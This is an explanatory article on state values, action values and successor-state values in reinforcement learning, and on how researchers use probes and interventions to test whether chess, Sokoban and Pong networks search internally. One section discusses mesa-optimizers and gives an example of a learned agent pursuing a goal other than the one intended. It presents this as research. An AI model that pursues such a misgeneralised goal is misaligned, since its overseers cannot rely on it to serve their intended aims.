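# State values, action values and values of predicted states: what each implies about search inside a neural network

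## What are the three kinds of value, and what counts as internal search?

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to act, a value is an estimate of future reward. A trained neural network can contain such estimates in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An estimate can be for the current situation, for an action the network could take, or for a situation it predicts an action would lead to.

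A network that contains a score of this sort might choose its actions by searching, which means producing several candidate actions, predicting where each one leads, scoring the predictions and picking the best. It might equally be reacting, because training may have tuned it so that a situation triggers a good action directly, as a practised driver brakes at a red light without considering alternatives. Simple arithmetic also relates the scores to one another, so a researcher looking for one kind can easily find another instead. Only scores for predicted situations appear, at first sight, to be part of a search.

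### States, actions and rewards

A state, written s, is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. An action, a, is a move the agent can make in that state. Each action takes the agent to a new state, s', and brings a reward, a single number that can be zero or negative. A transition model is anything that lets an agent predict which state follows from a given state and action. It is usually written P(s'|s,a), the probability of arriving in s' after taking a in s.

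Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks on a standard text description of the board that omits nearly all of the game's history. This description is not quite a state. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position comes up three times, so two games with the same description can differ in what may happen next.

A policy, π, is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability π(a|s) for each action. Any such rule counts as a policy, whether it is a lookup table or a program that calculates for an hour before each move. In the artificial systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network. A reactive policy maps the state to an action without representing and comparing the outcomes of alternative actions.

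The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next move, 9 if it comes on the move after that, and 8.1 if it comes on the third move. At γ = 0, only the reward on the next move counts.

### State values, action values and the identity that links them

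The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. A successor-state value V(s') is the value of a state s' that an action would lead to. V(s) and V(s') come from the same function, but to obtain V(s') the agent must represent a state other than its present one.

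All of these depend on how the agent will act later, so they belong to a particular policy, and a change of policy changes them. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the action value minus the state value. It measures how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

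Action values and successor-state values stand in an exact relation, one of a family known as Bellman equations after the mathematician Richard Bellman. To derive it, split the return into the reward for the next move and the discounted return from everything after it: G = r₁ + γG', where G' is the return counted from the next state onwards. Now suppose the agent is in s and takes a. The average of r₁ is the expected immediate reward, r(s,a). The average of G' depends on which state comes next. With probability P(s'|s,a) that state is s', and from there the agent acts as usual, so the return it can expect is by definition V(s'). Weighting every possible successor by its probability gives

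Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

where the sum runs over all the states s' that might follow.

Suppose an agent starts at S and can go through a left door to room A or a right door to room B, with no reward for going through either door. Each room allows a single move, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 10 in A and 6 in B, so V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 6. With γ = 0.9, the identity gives Q(S,left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Q(S,right) = 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the agent always goes left, V(S) = 9, and the advantage is 0 for left and −3.6 for right. V(S), Q(S,left) and the discounted value of room A are all 9, which makes the three easy to confuse.

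An agent that tosses a coin at S has the same two action values, because it behaves the same way once inside a room, but its state value is 7.2 and its advantages are +1.8 and −1.8. Randomness in the environment enters through P, so it can change the action values themselves. If the left door were faulty and opened onto B one time in five, Q(S,left) would be 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 8.28.

Designers sometimes build the split between state value and advantage into a network. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network with two streams, one for V and one for the advantages, which it combines into action values. This design is useful because in many states the choice of action hardly matters, while a good estimate of the state's value always helps learning. But if the network simply adds the two streams, different outputs can give the same action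 values. In the two-room example, V = 9 with advantages 0 and −3.6 gives the correct action values of 9 and 5.4, but so does V = 14 with advantages −5 and −8.6. One remedy is to subtract the largest advantage from all of them before adding, which forces the best action to have advantage 0 and so ties the V stream to the state's value. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that practitioners prefer a slightly different formula because it makes training more stable, even though the streams then lose their original meaning, so the output of a stream labelled "value" may not be the state's value.

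### How an agent chooses with each value

An agent at S that has only V(S) = 9 cannot tell which door to take. If it has the two action values, it can pick the door with the larger one without knowing what lies behind either door. An agent that has the function V but no action values can still choose by searching one step ahead, if it also has a transition model. The model predicts that the doors lead to A and B, and V scores those states 10 and 6. The agent then discounts the scores, adds any immediate reward and takes the door with the higher total. A table of action values already contains the results this search would give, even if the search was never run.

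Ruoss and colleagues built these procedures for chess and trained a separate network for each. Their training data came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, which estimated the chance of winning for positions and for individual moves.

- The action-value network takes a position and a legal move. It spreads its prediction over 128 bands of winning chance, and the average of these is the move's score. A program runs the network once for every legal move, roughly 30 in an average position, and plays the move with the highest score.
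- The state-value network takes a position and nothing else. To play, the program has to make each legal move in turn, run the network on the position that results, written s' = T(s,a), and pick the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
- A network that learned to copy Stockfish's preferred move needs a single run. It gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the program plays the likeliest legal one.

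The paper calls all of these players searchless, meaning that no program explores long sequences of moves during play. The state-value player does compare predicted outcomes one move deep, if one counts program and network together. But ordinary code outside the network lists the moves, predicts the resulting positions and makes the final choice, while the network only scores each position it receives. Looking at that code can't show whether a network does anything like this internally, within one forward pass (a single run from input to output).

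### Learning with and without a model

Model-free methods learn values or policies directly from experience. Suppose the agent already has V(A) = 10 and starts with Q(S,left) = 0. Each time it goes left, it arrives in A and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward plus 0.9 × V(A). If it moves halfway each time, the estimate goes to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and approaches 9. The agent never predicts that the left door leads to A, because it updates the estimate only after arriving there. The final values satisfy the Bellman identity, although the agent has no transition model and never computed the sum over possible successors.

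Model-based learning computes values from a transition model and an estimate of the rewards. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, a psychology article, describes this as predicting the outcome of each candidate action and combining the prediction with separate knowledge of what that outcome is currently worth. This takes a lot of computation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* contrasts it with a model-free system, which needs little computation and keeps its values in a look-up table, but cannot revise its policy after the environment changes until it has experienced the long-term consequences.

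The two rooms show the practical difference between looking up a value learned in the past and computing one now from predicted outcomes. Suppose the payment in A drops from 10 to 1, and the agent discovers this while in A, without having come through the left door. An agent that computes values from a model gets 0.9 for left and 5.4 for right, and switches doors at once. An agent that relies on stored action values still has 9 for left, even if it has corrected V(A) to 1, so it goes left again. With the halfway rule, that one trip lowers the stored value to 4.95, just below the 5.4 for right. A slower rule would need more trips.

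"Model-free" and "model-based" describe how a system learned, so neither label establishes what method the trained network uses. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) cites earlier work in which planning-like computation emerged through model-free training. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found plans and part of a transition model in a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through model-free training. Conversely, Stockfish searches, but a network that learns to reproduce its scores may compute them by a quite different method.

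*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* also distinguishes computation inside the policy from thinking that the policy selects as an action. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is thinking through its actions, and researchers can read the text. Computation inside a forward pass leaves no such text, so researchers have to examine the activations to study it.

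### Reading and changing activations

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict some quantity from them. They run the network in many situations, record the activations h at some layer, and label each record with the quantity, such as the true value of the state. For a linear probe, they then fit weights p so that p·h is close to the label. If the probe also predicts well in new situations, the activations contain information about that quantity.

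Decoding a quantity from a network's activations with a probe does not establish that the network uses it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of probes that read "king safety" from the internal layers of the chess network AlphaZero. Such a probe might instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety, and its accuracy alone would not show which one it tracks. This problem is worse for values, because a won position differs from a lost one in many ways and a probe for V can rely on any of them.

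An intervention changes the activations and observes what changes in the output. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use one that alters the activations as little as possible while raising a probe's reading to a chosen target α. If the reading is below the target, the new activations are

h' = h + (α − p·h) p / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the squared length of p. Take h = (1, 5) and p = (2, 0), so that the reading is 2. Raising it to 6 means adding (2, 0), which gives h' = (3, 5) and leaves the second number alone. If the network then acts as the new reading would lead one to expect, there is good reason to think that the quantity plays a part in its choices.

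Interventions are also difficult. NicholasKees and janus wonder what it would mean to make a chess network represent its king as safe without disturbing everything else it represents about the board. An edit that is too strong can break the network. They also point out that experiments tend to test something narrower than the hypothesis behind them. For example, failing to find candidate moves with a linear probe is evidence against candidates in a form that a linear probe can read, but the network may represent them in another form.

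### Four parts of a search

Generate-and-evaluate search has four parts:

1. Candidates: the system represents at least two alternative actions or plans.
2. Predicted outcomes: it represents, for each candidate, something of what would follow.
3. One evaluator: the same scoring function applies to all the predicted outcomes, so that their scores are comparable.
4. Selection: the choice depends on the scores.

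In the two-room example, the candidates are left and right, the predicted outcomes are rooms A and B, the evaluator is V (discounted by 0.9 for both rooms), and selection is the step that picks the candidate with value 9 over the one with value 5.4.

Leaving out any one of the four parts shows why the definition needs it. An agent might represent itself going left into A, and go left because of that representation. This is look-ahead, since a representation of the future affects the present choice, but with a single candidate the agent has nothing to compare. An agent with stored scores of 9 and 5.4 does compare, but it does not predict the rooms those scores would evaluate. Another agent might predict both rooms but have one learned response to A and an unrelated one to B, each connected to its own door. If an unfamiliar room were put behind the right door, this agent would have no common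 standard to score it with, whereas an agent with a general evaluator could at least try. Finally, a network might compute candidates, outcomes and scores but act through a separate pathway, so that the scores have no effect on what it does.

A search can also go more than one step deep, which helps when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the agent's estimate of V(A) is 5 instead of 10. A one-step search compares 4.5 with 5.4 and goes right, the wrong choice. If the agent follows its model one move further, to the payments themselves, it no longer uses the faulty estimate, and left wins by 9 to 5.4. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* repeats the general point from standard theory that planning at decision time is most effective when the agent's policy or values are poor but its model of transitions is accurate.

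### Two published definitions

Much of the discussion of search in AI safety goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" coined as the opposite of "meta". The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, and the person who designed it did the optimizing. They give TreeQN as an example of what a network optimizer might look like. Its designers built a tree search over predicted states into the calculation of its action values.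 Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained to output action values could in principle learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) needed a definition they could test on a particular network, and theirs is closer to everyday planning. They define a plan as any sequence of future actions, so a network can have a plan without having compared it with alternatives. In a search, the network generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value. It can make these predictions with rules of thumb or a partial model instead of representing the resulting state exactly, but it must explicitly represent competing plans and select among them. They concluded, with low confidence, that their own Sokoban network does not do this.

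The definitions differ in what the system searches over and what scores the options. Hubinger and colleagues allow a search over outputs alone, without predicted consequences. They would count a network as an optimizer if it internally tried several answers to an equation and kept the one with the smallest error, while Taufeeque and colleagues would say that this network has no plans and so does no search. But Taufeeque and colleagues do not require an explicitly represented objective function. In their definition, the network selects the plan with the highest value, wherever that value comes from.

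Learned values fall between the two. V(A) = 10 is a forecast of reward, not a definition of what counts as reward. One could say that a network that compares V(A) with V(B) has an explicit objective, because it steers towards whatever V scores highly. One could also say that it has none, because V only summarises rewards that were determined during training by a standard outside the network. The wording of Hubinger and colleagues allows either answer. The four-part definition avoids the dispute by requiring a single evaluator, whether or not that evaluator counts as an objective. It also requires predicted outcomes, so a network can fail it and still be an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

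Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, care about this because a network that searches may be searching for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might navigate just as skilfully to red objects that are not doors. Some researchers hoped that finding the search process inside a network would reveal its goal, but the post *searching for searching for search* now says the approach has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

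Search doesn't have to involve listing moves and scoring them. NicholasKees and janus accept that the familiar algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine the set of solutions, but they doubt that people usually work this way. Strong chess players see groups of pieces as single units, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. People also search over constraints. Someone planning a long trip knows that almost any successful plan will involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, and can settle that before choosing among complete plans. A chess player may look for threats, since every good plan has to deal with them. In a network that worked like this, the candidates might be threats or subproblems, and a researcher looking only for candidate moves would miss them. The four-part definition therefore describes one kind of search, and a network that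 doesn't meet it could still be doing something that should count as search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

NicholasKees and janus observe that a short program that searches can replace a book of memorised chess openings, so training that favours compact solutions might favour search. But searching takes more computation than looking up a move. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models and the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues, also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take in one forward pass. Because each layer has its own weights, a search that used its evaluator at several depths in the network would have to learn it separately at each one. This is less of a problem for a search that scores its candidates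 in parallel, because a transformer layer uses the same weights at every position of its input. A shallow comparison of several successors is therefore easier to fit into a forward pass than a deep search tree.

The table shows what each encoding supplies by itself, assuming a researcher knows for certain which value the network carries. None of them supplies selection, because a score can be present in the activations without influencing the choice.

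| Encoding | What it supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| V(s), for the current state | An evaluator | Candidates, predicted outcomes, selection |
| Q(s,a), for each action | A ranking of the actions | Predicted outcomes, an evaluator that scores them, selection |
| V(s'), for the successors of several actions | Candidates, predicted outcomes, one evaluator | Selection |

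## Does a score for the current situation indicate search?

A score for the current situation is weak evidence of search. The score alone doesn't determine which action to take, and a common way of training networks produces such scores even in policies that react without looking ahead.

### One number shared by every option

In the two-room example, V(S) = 9 for an agent that always goes left. If the rooms are swapped, so that the payment of 10 is behind the right door, and the agent always goes right, V(S) is still 9, but the best action is now to go right. So no rule that uses only V(S) can choose the best action in both cases.

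The same holds inside a network that gives each action a score h(a) and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual formula, called softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(h(a)) / Σ exp(h(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Adding V(s) to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(V(s)), which cancels. V(s) can affect the choice only in combination with something else. A chess policy might have learned to exchange pieces when it is ahead, for example. That policy would use V(s) but would still be reactive.

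*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which acting well and predicting value require entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To act perfectly, the agent only has to know whether the current part is defective. The value of a perfect agent's situation, V(s), depends on how many parts are left, since the agent will judge all of them correctly. With ten parts to go, V(s) is the same whether the current part is sound or defective. An agent that knew only this value would do best to reject every part, because that keeps the episode going.

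With a transition model, an agent can apply V to the predicted outcomes instead, and this can work better than following a policy directly. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which AlphaZero's value network reached a rating of 1992 without tree search, while its policy network reached 1777. Their own small state-value model solved 77.5% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 65.7% for a model of the same size trained to copy Stockfish's moves. They think much of the gap in puzzle scores may come from the training data, because the copying model saw only Stockfish's preferred moves.

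*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) uses a state-value network of the same design both in a program that looks one move ahead and in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of moves. The network's output for the current position does not show which of these programs is using it, or whether either is.

### Where a reactive network gets its state value

V(s) in a reactive network most often comes from actor-critic training methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(s). Training uses this estimate to judge the actor's choices.

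Training changes the actor's weights in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. That direction is called the policy gradient, and it is proportional to

Σ μ(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. μ(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would raise the probability of action a fastest. Actions with high values therefore have more influence on the weight update than actions with low values.

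Now subtract from every Q(s,a) a number b(s), called a baseline, that depends on the state but not on the action. In each state this removes the following amount from the inner sum:

Σ b(s) ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The baseline can move outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The probabilities left inside always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the choice of baseline doesn't change the expected update. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives this proof and points out that it fails for a baseline that varies with the action, which cannot move outside the sum.

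In the two-room example, the agent that tosses a coin at S has action values of 9 for left and 5.4 for right, and a state value of 7.2. Suppose a single weight controls its choice, and a small increase in the weight raises the probability of going left by a quarter of that increase and lowers the probability of going right by the same amount. The gradient is 0.25 × 9 − 0.25 × 5.4 = 0.9. Subtracting the state value from each action value as a baseline gives 0.25 × 1.8 − 0.25 × (−1.8), which is also 0.9.

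In practice the agent does not know the action values and learns from one trip at a time. It divides by the action's probability to correct for how often it takes each action, so the return is multiplied by 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Without a baseline, a trip left gives an update of 4.5 and a trip right gives −2.7. The average is still 0.9, but every trip right makes the agent more likely to go right again because the reward was positive. With the baseline, a trip left gives 1.8 × 0.5 and a trip right gives −1.8 × −0.5, so both updates are 0.9. The baseline removes all the noise without ranking the doors. Subtracting 9 from the left return and 5.4 from the right return instead would make both updates zero, and the agent would keep choosing each door half the time.

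Actor-critic methods usually go further and use V for the next state as well, so that they needn't wait for the whole return. They compute

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

and make the action more likely if δ is positive. When the coin-tossing agent goes left, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 7.2 = 1.8, which is the advantage of going left. This looks like scoring a successor, but the agent is already standing in room A, and it hasn't scored room B at all. The proof about baselines covers only the V(s) in this formula. A wrong V(s') can mislead training: if the critic put room A at 5, δ would be −2.7 and the agent would learn to avoid the better door.

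Deleting the critic after training would not change what the agent does in any situation, because the policy head computes the action probabilities without using the critic's output. The agent would need the critic again only for further training, or if someone put a search program around the agent.

### Shared and separate networks

Deleting the critic's output leaves the information behind it in the network. The policy head and the value head often share a body of layers, called a trunk. Training adjusts the trunk to reduce the critic's errors as well as to improve the actions, so the trunk comes to carry the information the critic uses. If the value head is a linear function of the last shared layer, a linear probe on that layer can recover the critic's estimate, because the value head is itself such a probe.

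Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network with this design. They trained probes to predict the critic's output from earlier layers, and these explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of its variance. They suspect that the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the length of its remaining route almost determines the value. If they are right, a probe can predict the value almost perfectly by reading the plan, without finding a separate estimate of how good the situation is.

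A policy with its own separate network can carry more information about value than a network shared between the policy and the value prediction, even though nothing trains the separate one to predict value. Garcin and colleagues tested several actor-critic methods on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the return that followed. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy, the separate actor carried 37% more information about value than the shared network did.

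They considered two explanations. The critic might have trained the actor, through the updates, to extract value information, or it might have led the agent into situations where more of that information was visible. To tell these apart, they estimated what share of the value information in the observations was preserved in the actor's activations. It was about 89% in the shared network and 90% in the separate actor. So the separate actor was no better at extracting the information, which favours the second explanation, at least for PPO.

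These results make a successful value probe on a policy network less surprising. Most of the information about value in the game's images passes through the policy, whether or not it is needed to choose actions. But mutual information counts information in any form, and some of it may be in a form that a linear probe would miss.

Adding value information to the actor did not reliably improve play, either. One extra training objective arranged the actor's activations according to differences in state value. In PPO it raised the surviving share of value information to about 99%, but it generally made performance worse across the methods tested. A method that trains the actor's layers to predict value in separate training phases did improve performance when it used large and varied batches of experience. Garcin and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that holds across levels,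 and think it matters less whether that information concerns value.

### Looking for state values in Pong players

In the LessWrong post *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for V(s) in agents that had learned to play Pong with PPO. They saw this as a first step towards finding search, and thought that a policy network would probably need some internal representation of value to choose its actions. The assembly-line example shows that it doesn't necessarily need one. They mostly studied their most capable agent with separate policy and value networks, and did not inspect the agents with a shared trunk.

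Their main method finds a value-like direction in the activations without being told any values. They recorded each moment of a game from both players' points of view. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the two values should be opposite. If the probe gives scores f₁ and f₂ to the two views, training minimises

(f₁ + f₂)² + α[(1 − |f₁|)² + (1 − |f₂|)²]

The first term is zero when the scores are opposite. The second, with weight α, rewards scores near 1 or −1, which keeps the probe from scoring everything as zero.

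In the value network, this method had some success at late layers, with particular choices of the second term. In the policy network and in early layers, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. This is because, when the game is close, a probe that tracks the ball's position gets a lower loss than one that reports the true values. A probe that gives 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side has a loss of zero. A probe that correctly reports values of 0.1 and −0.1 in an even rally has a loss of 1.62α. Changing α did not help much.

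Dumas and colleagues also trained probes with the value head's outputs as labels, and these probes identified a value in the policy network. But they did not quantify how well their probes matched the agent's value estimates or the actual discounted rewards. The labels were also poor, because the value head predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed the paddle. A probe could therefore match it fairly well just by detecting a missed ball.

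*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) shows how one could measure such a result more strictly. It probes policies for the state of a hidden automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, and compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the commonest state:

recovery = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

If the value in Pong is "even" in 90% of frames, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. The paper also tests probes on random play, because an agent's own behaviour may keep it in a few easily recognised states. It then edits the activations along the direction the probe found, to see whether this changes the action more than a random edit of the same size does. Even a high recovery means, in the paper's wording, that the state is linearly recoverable "and nothing more".

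In notes posted under their article, Dumas and colleagues propose checks for single-player games. One is to compare the probe's values with the returns the agent gets in games the probe has not seen. Another is to plan with the probed values and see whether the resulting behaviour matches the policy's. A match would show that the probe had found a useful value function, but the planning would happen in the researchers' program. A well-trained reactive policy should choose much the same actions as a good planner, so it could also pass this test.

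A reader of the post asked why an evaluation that the policy relied on would appear in the last layer rather than in the middle. The question matters when looking for search because a network has to score its options before it can choose among them. The reply was that the middle layers had also been probed, but the features describing the ball were too prominent there.

### Other uses for a state value

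A network may use V(s) without search, most simply to forecast how well things will go. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a chess model trained on human games, with one head that predicts the move a human would play and another that predicts how the game will end if play continues as humans would play it. The second head's output is something like confidence, and the first head does not need it to predict moves.

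The same paper uses Stockfish to estimate the value of a position under best play. The difference between the two values gives a rough measure of difficulty. If a position is winning for Stockfish but only even for a human, the human is likely to make a mistake. One state value alone is a poorer guide, because an even chance could mean that the position is balanced or that it is winning but too hard for this player. So a probe that appears to read difficulty may be reading V(s), or vice versa.

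When the reward comes only at the end of a task, discounting also makes V(s) rise as the agent gets closer. For the agent that always goes left, V(s) is 9 at S and 10 in room A. A network that tracks its progress will therefore carry something close to a state value. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) monitors robots while they work by applying linear probes to the activations of networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Such a monitor can be useful whether or not the robot's network searches.

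V(s) can also help an agent decide whether to stop. If someone offers the agent 8 to quit at S, the agent that always goes left should refuse, because it expects 9, while the coin-tossing agent should accept, because it expects 7.2. V(s) settles this choice only because it equals the action value of carrying on, and it still doesn't help the agent choose a door.

A program can also use values to decide when to think longer. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes played aimlessly in won positions, because many moves had nearly the same winning chance and nothing favoured the quickest win. The program therefore checked whether the top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish preferred. These scores belonged to moves, but a network could use V(s) to decide when to spend more computation. V(s) would be a crude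 signal, because thinking longer helps when it might change the choice, and that depends on the differences between the options, which V(s) leaves out.

### When an evaluator becomes evidence of search

The best argument for treating V(s) as evidence of search is that an evaluator is one of the four parts of a generate-and-evaluate search, and perhaps the hardest to learn. A network that has learned V for the states it visits has also learned it for many of the states its actions lead to, since it visits those a moment later. If the network can also represent rooms A and B while it is still at S, it could score them with the same evaluator. AlphaZero's results suggest that this could help, since scoring the next positions with its value network worked better than following its policy network directly.

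That makes internal search more plausible in a network with a good V(s), but finding V(s) does little to distinguish networks that search from networks that react. Suppose a researcher would find a readable V(s) in 95% of networks that search and in 90% of comparable networks that react. These numbers are invented, but the results from shared and separate networks suggest that the rate for networks that react should be high. Finding V(s) would then multiply the odds of search by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, raising odds of 1 to 4 to about 1.06 to 4.

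Failing to find V(s) would not rule out search either. An agent that searches one step ahead has to score A and B, but not S. If it does have a value for S, that value may come from the search, because V(S) for an agent that takes the better door is the higher of the two discounted scores, 9 and 5.4. A probe that reads 9 at S cannot show whether the network computed the value this way or learned it directly.

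The evaluator is stronger evidence of search if the network also applies it to predicted states. While the agent is still at S, the same evaluator would have to score the network's representation of room A at about 10 and that of room B at about 6, early enough in the forward pass for the scores to affect the choice of door.

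## Do separate scores for each action indicate search?

An agent at S with Q(S,left) = 9 and Q(S,right) = 5.4 can choose a door from those two numbers alone. Action values are closer to a decision than a single V(s), but they are not much better evidence of search. An agent can learn them by trial and error and store them, and almost any good policy network produces numbers that behave like action values, however it chooses its actions.

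### Learning action values by trial and error

The best-known method is Q-learning, which dates from 1989. After each move, the agent updates one stored number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s' is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s'. The step size η scales each update.

Suppose every stored number starts at 0, η is one half, and the agent keeps going left. On the first trip, Q(S,left) stays at 0 because the number for room A is still 0. The agent then collects the reward of 10 in A, which raises the number for A to 5. On the second trip, Q(S,left) moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5, to 2.25, and the number for A rises to 7.5. On the third trip, Q(S,left) reaches 4.5. Over repeated trips, the reward's effect spreads back to the choice of door, until Q(S,left) is close to 9. Trips to the right bring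 Q(S,right) to 5.4 in the same way. From then on, the agent chooses a door just by picking the larger number.

The maximum in the rule compares alternatives, as a small search would, but the alternatives are stored numbers for a state the agent has already reached, and the agent needs the maximum only while learning. The maximum also changes what the numbers mean. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) contrasts Q-learning with SARSA, a method that uses the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA therefore estimates Q(s,a) for the agent's current policy, while Q-learning estimates it for the best policy. If room A had a second move that gave no reward, and the agent chose between the two moves by coin toss, SARSA's estimate for the left door would settle around 4.5, while Q-learning's would still approach 9.

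When there are too many states for a table, a network with weights θ produces the numbers. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, give the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

[r + γ max Q(s',b; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ)]²

where θ⁻ is a slowly changing copy of the weights that keeps the target steady. The next state s' comes from recorded experience, so this objective never requires the network to predict it. The network might learn to predict it anyway, but its action values would look the same if it didn't.

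These values can also be badly wrong without harming the choice. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, remark that Q-learning methods can work well even though the values they estimate in practice are very inaccurate. An agent with stored values of 20 and 3 goes through the same door as one with 9 and 5.4. A probe for the true action values could therefore miss the numbers a network uses.

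### Why a good policy seems to contain action values

A network trained directly as a policy has no obvious need for action values, but it usually ends up with something very like them. The reason is clearest in entropy-regularised learning, which pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The entropy of a policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 for a coin toss between two. In each state, the agent wants the policy that maximises

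Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + τH

where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus.

The solution takes three steps, which follow the derivation by Schulman and colleagues. Start with a candidate policy p that favours actions with high values:

p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Rearranging this gives Q(s,a) = τ log p(a) + τ log Z. Putting that into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

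τ log Z − τ Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/p(a))

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So the best policy is p itself, and the best attainable total is τ log Z. This total is the "soft" state value V(s), which includes the entropy bonus. Taking the logarithm of p then gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

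*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) states the same result for whole sequences of actions, where Q(s,a) must also include the bonuses the agent will earn later. As τ approaches 0, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum over actions.

In the two-room example with τ = 1, left gets a probability of exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(5.4)) = 0.973. V(S) is 9.027, the sum of an expected reward of 8.904 and an entropy bonus of 0.123. The log-probabilities are −0.027 for left and −3.627 for right, so they differ by 3.6, as the action values do.

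As with any softmax, adding the same number to both action values leaves the probabilities unchanged, and here it raises V(s) by that number. The policy's outputs therefore don't determine V(s), which has to come from somewhere else, such as a value head. They determine the difference between the action values only if τ is known, since a difference of 36 at a temperature of 10 would give the same probabilities.

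O'Donoghue and colleagues used this relation to estimate Q(s,a) from a policy network's action probabilities and its value head's output, without adding any weights. They then trained those estimates with Q-learning alongside the usual policy updates. Across the full set of Atari video games, the combination scored best in 34, Q-learning alone in 10 and the policy method alone in 7, with ties in the other 6. Schulman and colleagues prove that, with entropy regularisation, the gradient for fitting action values is the same as a policy gradient plus a term for fitting V(s). In this setting, a network that learned action values is therefore not sharply distinct from one that learned a policy.

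A successful probe for action values on the last layers of a policy network is therefore unsurprising. Under the identity, each score h(a) in the policy head is Q(s,a)/τ plus a number shared by all the actions, so a linear policy head is already a probe for the differences between action values, just as a linear value head is a probe for V(s).

### Where the identity breaks down

The identity holds exactly only for a policy that is optimal for the regularised objective. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive their version for a table with a separate entry for every state and action. They say it is unlikely to hold exactly for a network, whose weights affect many states at once, but may hold approximately.

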